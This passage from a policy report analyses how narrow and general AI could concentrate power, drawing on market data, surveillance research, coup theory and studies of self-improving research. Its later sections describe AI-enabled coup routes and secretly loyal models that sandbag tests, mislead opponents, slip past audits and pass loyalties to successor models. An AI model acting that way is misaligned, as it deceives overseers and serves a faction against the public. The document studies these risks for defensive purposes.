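Even if nobody tries to steer anyone, people who all consult the same few models might come to think more alike. The effect could build up from small nudges. Suppose people's support for a policy has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale (a measure of how far opinions typically lie from the average). Everyone consults the same model, and each conversation moves a person a tenth of the way to the model's position:

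new opinion = 0.9 × old opinion + 0.1 × model's position

The last term is the same for everyone, so it changes the average but not the spread. The first term shrinks every difference between people by a tenth, so the standard deviation drops from 20 to 18. After ten conversations it would be 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7. If half the population used a second model with a different position, people would gather around two positions instead of one, and in the long run their opinions would vary only as much as the models' positions do.

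Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's views, even though users liked some models much more than others. So on policy questions, switching to a rival's assistant might expose a person to much the same influence. Models can still disagree, as Grok and GPT did when they recommended opposing parties in the election test of November 2026.

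People also tend to follow a machine that disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an algorithm with a built-in bias. They changed their answer about a third of the time when it disagreed and hardly ever when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from judging politics, and people may give up a guess about a photograph more easily than a belief. In writing, the choice of assistant matters. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes work by Padmakumar and He, who found that the variety of a model's suggestions affects how similar people's essays become.

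*DeliberationBench*, the most direct test of opinions, found no narrowing in the range of people's views. After the conversations with chatbots, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by about 0.1 points on the 0–10 scale, not significantly more than in the control group. In the deliberative polls, it had fallen by 0.13 points. Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together in the polls, but not after talking to chatbots.

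The formula is wrong here because it assumes that a model pulls everyone towards one position. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which would push people with different views in different directions. The formula also assumes that the effect doesn't fade between conversations, but the follow-up surveys show that much of it does. So it is reasonable to worry that shared models make people's opinions converge, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

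How strongly people agree with a policy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Two people can still disagree on a question while taking their facts, examples and choice of issues from the same model. Surveys of agreement would miss this, and experiments on policy have so far mostly relied on such surveys.

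## What concentrates control while AI remains narrow?

If most people end up using the same few AI systems, it will be mainly because of cost and convenience. Advanced AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, the chips it runs on are scarce, and people tend to use whatever comes with their phone or office software. This would all be true even if AI never became general. But so far no company has kept the technical lead for long, and governments that use narrow systems still need staff, who can refuse to cooperate.

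Most available figures are for language models, which are broader than narrow AI as this report defines it. The figures still matter here because companies make many narrow products from these models. A program built from scratch for one job, such as Stockfish, can be cheap enough for almost anyone to own.

### Large fixed costs and cheap copies

Training is a fixed cost, so it doesn't grow with the number of users. If it costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million users spends $100 a user and a company with a billion users spends $1. Suppose answering each user's questions costs another $20 a year. To break even within a year, the small company has to charge $120 and the large one $21. If both charge $60, the large company makes $39 billion that year and the small one loses $60 a user.

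Korinek and Vipra (2024) add in *Concentrating Intelligence* that one model can serve many industries. A company that already sells to programmers can therefore adapt its model and enter the legal software market more cheaply than a newcomer.

The advantage of size is smaller for AI companies than in ordinary software, where an extra user costs almost nothing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. If a company in that position doubled its users without doing more research, its compute cost per user would fall by a quarter. Training made up a somewhat larger share of Anthropic's costs that year, at $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion for running its models, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

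### Chips, electricity and money

A developer also needs somewhere to train and run its models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them depend on Nvidia for chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the exception, gets about three-quarters of its compute from chips it designed itself.

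OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and nearly all of them belonged to other companies. The owner of a data centre can raise the rent or decline to renew the lease, though it can't rewrite a tenant's system prompt. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was already building rival models. Korinek and Vipra warned that year that Microsoft could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. The two developers now rent from at least five providers between them, so each provider has less power over them.

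A shortage of chips gives their owners more power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a rough estimate that the amount of text the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If there isn't enough capacity for everyone, the owners have to ration it by price or choose whom to serve, and those that make their own models have a reason to serve themselves first.

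Few newcomers could raise the sums that the largest AI developers plan to spend on data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts these plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the developers' profits, but doubts that a lack of funding will hold Anthropic back soon.

Still, the 71% figure doesn't prove that anyone can dictate terms, because five rivals share it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reviews the economic argument that a high market share can come from efficiency as well as from weak competition. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

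### Data, defaults and the cost of switching

A company with more users collects more conversations, which can improve its model and attract still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop to find how strong it must be before a market with several competitors becomes a monopoly. A simulation can't show how strong the loop is in practice, and Korinek and Vipra think it is fairly weak because user data isn't the main source of improvement. If a company's tenth million conversations barely improve its model, a competitor with nine million is at little disadvantage.

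Data that companies already hold may matter more. Google, Meta and xAI train models on material from their own platforms, and many websites have blocked the programs that collect text for training. A newcomer may therefore be unable to collect text that older companies collected freely.

Default placement wins users even if the product is no better than its rivals. Google and Microsoft have built their models into the email and office programs that many people use at work. In web search, Google valued default placement so highly that it paid phone and browser makers $26.3 billion for it in 2021, although users could change the setting in seconds. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly through such payments. Few people look for another assistant, so the company that supplies the default also writes the instructions that most people's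 assistant follows.

Businesses face a larger cost when they switch. Suppose a better model would save a company $10,000 a month, but rewriting its prompts, testing the results and retraining staff would cost $120,000. The switch would take a year to pay for itself. If a new model takes the lead every couple of months, several others will have led by then, so the company may reasonably keep its current model. The leading model can therefore change often while customers rarely switch. Assistants that keep notes on their users may discourage switching further, since a new assistant would have to start without those notes.

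### Does the market tend towards monopoly?

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets also began with fierce competition and heavy losses, and ended with one or a few companies that could charge what they liked. They attribute this to economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data, and users' reluctance to switch. AI shares most of these features, but its network effects are much weaker because one person's chatbot doesn't directly improve when a friend starts using it.

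Fierce competition can lead to monopoly when fixed costs are high. If two models are nearly interchangeable, each company can win customers by cutting its price slightly, until prices barely cover the cost of answering questions and leave nothing to pay for training. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Investors can cover the losses for years, but not indefinitely.

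The number of companies that can survive depends on how fast research and training costs grow compared with what customers pay beyond the cost of running the models. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year beyond that cost, and each developer has to spend $8 billion a year on research and training to keep up. If developers divide the market evenly, it can support five. If research and training costs then triple each year while the $40 billion doubles, the market can support three developers after one year and two after two years. If both triple each year, it can still support all five.

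Recent figures look more like the second case. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in the year to August and Anthropic's had more than tripled in a single quarter. Korinek and Vipra left open whether revenue or costs would grow faster in the long run, and two years later the answer is still unclear. Neither can triple every year for long. If revenue growth slows before growth in the cost of keeping up does, some developers will have to merge, specialise or stop.

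A company with the best programming model can also use it to build the next one faster, an advantage the old platforms lacked. This might widen its lead, though the effect should be weaker for narrow tools, which help with only some of the work.

### How long a lead lasts

If one company's lead were widening, that company would stay in first place. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks each. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100 days.

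Epoch AI's count of leader changes overstates the turnover among companies, because it includes cases where a company replaces its own model. Epoch AI lists five reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2025, and four of them were OpenAI's. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic took first place in June 2026 for the first time since 2024. OpenAI led again in September, and in November the two companies held the top two places. The lead changes hands among very few companies, and Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

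Open-weight models are the main check on these companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because it counts an open model as having caught up even if it is probably still a little behind. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months.

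The average difference in scores also supports the longer figure. The open models scored 8 points lower, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the open models were nearly seven months behind at that rate. Estimates for particular skills, collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are similar.

| What Epoch AI compared | When | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, generous test | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
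| Overall capability, generous test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, stricter test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Skill at hacking and computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers couldn't see in advance, and the leading companies don't release everything they have.

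Falling prices also limit what a company can earn from a lead. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after launching GPT-4, equivalent to halving it every five and a half months. Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card have matched the abilities of frontier models within about a year. Epoch AI notes that a company that stops improving its models will soon have nothing special to sell.

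This benefits customers, because last year's capabilities cost little and come from many suppliers. But it also means that a company at the frontier has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, which favours those with the most money. Competition can therefore spread control over older AI among many companies while a few keep control over the newest.

### What open weights disperse

Open weights let more people steer their own copies of a model, but don't provide the chips or customers needed to offer it widely. A school can download an open-weight model, steer it and run it for 500 pupils on its own server. But it would struggle to offer that version to 50 million people, because it would need to rent a data centre, probably from one of the companies that own most of the compute, and persuade people to replace the assistant on their phones. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's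 six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The need for compute and customers may help explain this, though lower prices and limited access to foreign markets probably matter too.

Dispersal also depends on developers continuing to publish their models, since people who have downloaded an old model can keep it but can't make its developer share the next one. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because it had started late and couldn't compete with the best closed models. These commercial reasons can change. Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

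### How tasks divide among firms

The economist Robin Hanson long argued that AI was unlikely to arrive in one breakthrough that put a single system far ahead, and the frequent changes of leader since 2024 are consistent with that. But in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's proposal for many limited services, he points out that small innovations don't guarantee small companies. How services divide among firms depends on the size of the tasks, meaning how much work a single system has to do together because splitting it up would be wasteful.

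Hanson draws on economists' research into why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. A car maker can buy tyres from another company because a contract can specify a tyre exactly. It is more likely to design the car's overall shape itself, because every change affects many other parts. If most AI tasks are like tyres, thousands of firms can each supply one, but if most are like the overall design, a few large firms will do nearly everything. Hanson expects most to be like tyres, and notes that Marx and Engels were wrong to predict that capitalism would end in a few giant firms.

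Hanson quotes several critics who expected larger tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system trained to do a whole job usually beats one assembled from separately designed parts. Another critic thought merging services would be more efficient if many of them needed similar abilities. The move to foundation models has since supported these critics. Hanson's reasoning works better for the products that companies build on those models. For example, a firm that sells software to dentists can buy the model from someone else.

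Better AI needn't produce bigger firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that a firm's preferred size depends on coordination, not competence. In its model, a firm prefers the size at which it produces the most value per unit of size. Suppose output per worker is 8 in a firm of 10 people, 10 in a firm of 100 and 9 in a firm of 1,000. If AI doubles everyone's productivity, these figures rise to 16, 20 and 18, and 100 is still the best size. But if AI reduces the meetings and misunderstandings that hold back the largest firm, raising its figure from 9 to 11, 1,000 becomes the best size.

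AI might also make contracts between firms easier to write and enforce, which would help small firms. The model can't show which effect will be stronger, and the paper warns that its results are not forecasts.

### Surveillance and protest in China

A state can use narrow AI to increase its power without owning the companies that make it. Facial recognition, for example, is narrow because it only matches faces to names. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether Chinese local governments buy it in response to protest, and whether it then reduces protest. They combined records of about 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports, with records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

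In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. It was harder to show that the technology worked, because governments that buy cameras are often those that expect trouble. Simply counting protests could therefore make the cameras look useless or even harmful.

Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not where officials have already installed cameras. They found that good weather increased protests less in cities with a lot of facial recognition than in similar cities with little, which suggests that the technology discourages people from protesting. This evidence is indirect, since governments that bought cameras may also have tightened control in other ways, and news reports miss some protests.

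The contracts also helped the suppliers. In the two years after winning one, companies produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. A later paper by the same researchers, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in imports of American AI.

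Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-Opt?* (2021) examines an older Chinese programme of digital surveillance. Where it was in place, local governments arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. Local governments also spent more on security, so the surveillance didn't let the state manage without police.

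AI can also weaken public institutions without replacing anyone in them. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that public offices rely on the effort it takes to write a complaint or an appeal to limit how many they receive. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. With AI, one person can write thousands of plausible letters. An office that uses another AI system to sort them then depends on whoever sets the sorting rules, because those rules determine which complaints its officials see and can act on.

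### People who can refuse

A narrow system can pick a face out of a crowd, but people still have to make the arrest, hold the prisoner and process the case, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the target. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and other commanders carried out the order.

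Refusal stops a leader only if too few people remain to carry out the order. Suppose an order needs 700 of a force's 1,000 members, but only 600 would obey, so it fails. The state then automates the force's paperwork, then its camera monitoring and then its transport planning, until the same order needs only 550 people. The order now succeeds, although nobody has become more obedient. No single step looked dangerous, and after the first two the order might still have failed because it needed more than 600 people.

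Watching people is one of the tasks that narrow AI can take over most easily. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, plus a large network of informers. Cameras and software that sorts messages could do much of that work with far fewer people. They can also help a government find officers likely to refuse an order to stop a protest, and replace them before it gives the order. If protest never starts, as the Chinese results suggest may sometimes happen, the government doesn't need to ask soldiers to stop it.

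Automating one task at a time also gives the remaining workers more leverage, because they become harder to do without. If an operation depends on ten tasks and machines do nine, the people who do the tenth can still stop it. But a smaller group is easier to pay well, watch and select for loyalty, so control still becomes more concentrated. An outside company that supplies the machines can also refuse, but this achieves little when rivals sell something similar, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows.

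How long people remain necessary depends on which tasks are hard to automate. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Narrow systems do best on routine work with many past examples, and putting down an uprising is rarely routine. A government could therefore need very few people for everyday surveillance but thousands of willing ones in a crisis.

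## What concentrates control if AI becomes general?

General AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a leader now needs, so a handful of people could do what used to take thousands. AI that does AI research could turn a developer's lead of a few months into a very large one, although a rough estimate from September 2026 suggests that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Milder versions of some of these conditions already exist. In 2026 companies and the US government limited the strongest hacking models to customers they had approved, and researchers built small models with hidden loyalties that auditing methods mostly failed to find.

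### Replacing the people who can refuse

Suppose a leader needs 1,000 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If machines do most of the work and the leader needs only 10 people, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even though each person is still just as likely to refuse.

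In real coups, though, one refusal rarely stops an order, and people don't decide independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

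Suppose 100 commanders all prefer the elected government, but each will obey whichever side he thinks most of the others will obey. If a broadcast convinces each of them that 60 others have joined the coup, all 100 go along with it, although none of them wanted it. A small force can therefore win if the rest of the armed forces do nothing, and Davidson thinks 10% could be enough.

A leader wouldn't need to persuade an army of machines to follow orders, and the remaining human soldiers could conclude that resistance was hopeless. Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that its training makes it refuse an order, the chance that none of them refuses is 99%. For 1,000 people who each independently have a 1% chance of refusing, it is 0.004%. This can also work in a country's favour, since a model that reliably refused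 illegal orders would refuse them in every robot.

A new regime also needs cooperation after it has taken power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. Strikes and slowdowns would put much less pressure on a government that could have machines do the workers' jobs. Such a government could eventually replace its own allies too.

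### Loyalty and access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. These capabilities go well beyond AGI as defined in this report. Forethought notes that in 2025 many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years.

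In this argument, the three risk factors are singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. The argument doesn't depend on there being only one developer left or on the country's democracy already being weak. It also doesn't require the AI to really be under human control, since a plotter could use a system that only appears to obey.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this, even if they aren't planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so it seems natural for military AI to follow his orders. Forethought describes a developer that trains military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and nobody notices the gap until the two conflict. War or another emergency would make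 such mistakes more likely, because officials would hurry to deploy the robots.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one actor while appearing to serve others. Forethought thinks the executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to create such a system. An executive would currently need skilled engineers to do the work, and any of them could report it. If AI systems replaced those engineers, the executive might not need any human help.

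Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one national project. Inside a developer, executives could keep a dangerous model from most employees on security grounds while using it themselves, and researchers would lose access when AI took over their jobs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Whoever controlled those copies would have more expert labour than any government employs today.

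These risk factors make one another worse. An executive with openly obedient AI engineers can tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which can then pass it on to later ones. Outside auditors are less likely to find the loyalty if they have only weaker AI. A secretly loyal model can also create exclusive access by doing its best work for one person and performing worse for everyone else, including in tests of its ability. It could give that person's opponents bad advice.

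The chain also makes it less reassuring that armies inspect what they buy. An army might check a weapon thoroughly just before delivery, years after someone tampered with an ancestor of the AI that designed the weapon.

### From control of AI to control of a state

Forethought describes several routes from these conditions to a seizure of power.

| Route | Who might use it | What has to exist first |
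|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to openly loyal military AI | A head of state or senior officer | Widely used autonomous forces that put one person's orders first |
| Giving orders to secretly loyal military AI | Most likely an AI company's executive | Widely used autonomous forces, and a loyalty that inspectors missed |
| Hacking military AI | A few people with much better hacking AI than everyone else | Widely used autonomous forces, preferably with shared weaknesses |
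| Building a new force in secret | A head of state, or the head of a dominant company | AI that designs weapons, and robots that can make them |
| A conventional coup, or gradual removal of limits on power | Officers or a head of state | Much better AI advice than opponents have, or loyal AI in government offices |

The conventional routes require the fewest technical advances because they don't depend on robot soldiers. For example, plotters could take control of an AI adviser that most officers consult and use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army supports the coup. That would create the shared expectation Singh describes without a radio broadcast.

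A head of state could also gain control gradually. Davidson cites Venezuela as a democracy that declined without AI, where an elected leader filled the courts and legislature with supporters over many years. That leader had to keep a large coalition on his side, which limited how openly he could act. AI officials would weaken that limit. They would also let a government enforce laws that it now mostly ignores for lack of staff, and it could enforce them only against opponents.

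Governments may also come to depend less on their citizens for money. Political scientists have found that states with large oil revenues are often less accountable to the public, because they need less from taxpayers. A government that got most of its income from a few AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but elected leaders have weakened several democracies in recent decades. The gradual route is the most plausible because of this record and its lower technical requirements. It is also the hardest to recognise, because each step may be legal and no single event marks the takeover.

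### How a lead could grow

Most of these routes are easier if one group has much better AI than everyone else. The size of its advantage depends on how long its lead is and how fast AI is improving:

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its rival. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same four-month lead makes the developer 16 times (2⁴) as capable, even though the rival is improving just as fast.

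The significance of a factor of 16 depends on what is doubling. If it is METR's time horizon, one model could handle 12-hour tasks while the other could handle 192-hour tasks, or nearly five working weeks. That gap wouldn't necessarily make anyone 16 times better at winning an election or running an army.

The lead could also shrink if rivals copy published methods, or grow if the leader earns enough to buy most of the new chips. If the leader's progress slows, everyone else will reach the same level a few months later. But those few months might be enough for someone to take power, and the new rulers could then stop their rivals from catching up.

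### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Developers have automated a lot of their programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first version of its coding agent, and each engineer produces about eight times as much code as before, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI improves AI.)

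At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). This spending shows heavy use, but producing more code doesn't necessarily mean that research progresses proportionally faster.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether the feedback from automating AI research is strong enough to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips from outside. Automating research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find, or the research may run short of something AI can't supply.

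The strength of the loop depends on the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, or how much training methods improve when research effort increases. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1, because research effort and training efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a better training method raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The third, and least certain, is how much extra research a developer gets from a model that scores one point higher.

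The estimate of that last number starts from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero or unclear. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

If a developer makes training 1% more efficient, its next model scores 0.065 index points higher. At 9% more research per index point, that model produces about 0.6% more research, which makes training another 0.6% more efficient. The following round adds only about 0.3%, and later rounds add even less. The total gain is a little over 2%, so the loop roughly doubles the original improvement and then fades. To keep going, each round would have to add at least as much as the one before, which requires about 15% more research per index point.

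On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. The 9% may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also needs chips and data, which more productive engineers don't supply. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have raised productivity more. If engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

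The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but also cite a more recent estimate of tenfold growth. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year too, which would raise the threshold again. The gap between 9% and 15% therefore isn't a reliable safety margin.

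In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors described their estimate as a very loose first draft. They think the acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, but that none of them is strong enough to rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In the system cards that developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to improve a program, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. The success rates of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks also support Naam's view that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do at work.

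*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) argues that AI has so far picked the low-hanging fruit of research. An agent may quickly find all the easy improvements to a program and then get stuck. METR's contest to speed up the training of a small model is a good test of this, because people had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that the agents, which started from a late version with few easy improvements left, contributed little.

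Even very good AI researchers might have to wait for experiments. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its products, and the rest went into experiments and other development. A million AI researchers who all need the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for them. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

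A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving AI, and at other work that a computer can check, without improving as much at persuasion or political strategy. Hacking is fairly easy to check, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. So one group could gain a large advantage in hacking well before anyone had AI that could plan a takeover.

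### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Hacking ability was the main reason developers restricted access to their strongest models in 2026. In April Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave access to its staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Glasswing members were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

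By June, the US government was deciding who could have access to the most advanced AI models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that President Trump signed an order that month for the government to check such models for up to 30 days before release. The order described the checks as voluntary. But when another directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company took both models offline, days after announcing them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies.

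On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

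OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, before making it available to paying ChatGPT users. It placed much tighter limits on GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI passed hundreds of the most serious findings to Linux's maintainers, and planned to extend access to the model to all approved customers of its security programme over the following weeks.

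Anthropic now sells essentially one model in two versions. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. Both versions cost the same. The public therefore gets a very general model, and approved organisations can also use its most dangerous capabilities.

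These restrictions fell far short of the exclusive access that could help someone take over a country. Many competing organisations had the models, often for defensive work, and some of the limits lasted only weeks. But the restrictions show how few people may decide who gets access. In June, one administration controlled access to the newest models of two competing companies.

Caution can also widen the gap between a developer and everyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model passes through research and internal use before outsiders get it, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Longer safety checks extend the period when only insiders can use a model. OpenAI says it monitors all internal use in which models can operate tools, which would help if an insider misused one, but outsiders can't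 easily confirm that the monitoring also covers the company's most senior executives.

The number of insiders may matter less as companies automate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading developer's workforce will grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI. If that happens, the number of people who know what a company's best model can do might stay the same or fall while the company's capacity grows a hundredfold.

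### What experiments show about hidden loyalties

A language model can have a hidden loyalty that ordinary testing may not reveal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes three small and medium-sized open-weight models that favoured a particular politician in certain circumstances and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Black-box audits, in which auditors examine a model's answers without access to how it was trained, detected few of the loyalties. The detection rate rose when auditors already knew which politician a model favoured, but it was still low.

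That is a serious weakness, since a real auditor would rarely know whom to suspect. If a model might serve any of 500 people or organisations, checking each one thoroughly takes a lot of work, and the false alarms accumulate.

To improve such methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. The 14 behaviours include secret loyalty to a country, excessive agreement with users and opposition to AI regulation. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked. Because the researchers know what each model is hiding, which they would not know for a real company's model, they can measure which auditing methods work.

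The experiments fall well short of Forethought's scenario. Making a model favour a politician in some conversations is much easier than building one that passes years of inspections, helps design its successors and then acts at the right moment. The experiments also don't show that any company has planted a loyalty on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. That description closely resembles Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts, which nobody seems to have planned.

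Detection might improve faster than concealment, particularly if auditors can inspect the training data and the model's internal workings. Forethought accepts this but worries that a company far ahead of the others would be the only one with good enough tools to check its own models.

### Would rivals, armies or the law prevent it?

AI capabilities have so far spread quickly, with the best open-weight models trailing the leaders by roughly four to six months. At the present rate of progress, that seems to leave a small group little time to exploit an advantage. If capability doubled every month, however, a model six months ahead would be 64 times as capable, and defenders with the older model might not find the flaws that attackers with the newer one were using. Defenders would also need enough chips.

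Competition among developers offers more protection. Several companies with similar models can inspect one another's work, and an army can buy from more than one of them. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if a single project leads by a wide margin. This is one reason it opposes merging AI development into a national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. But competition protects a country less against its own head of state than against a company executive. The US government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon found other suppliers.

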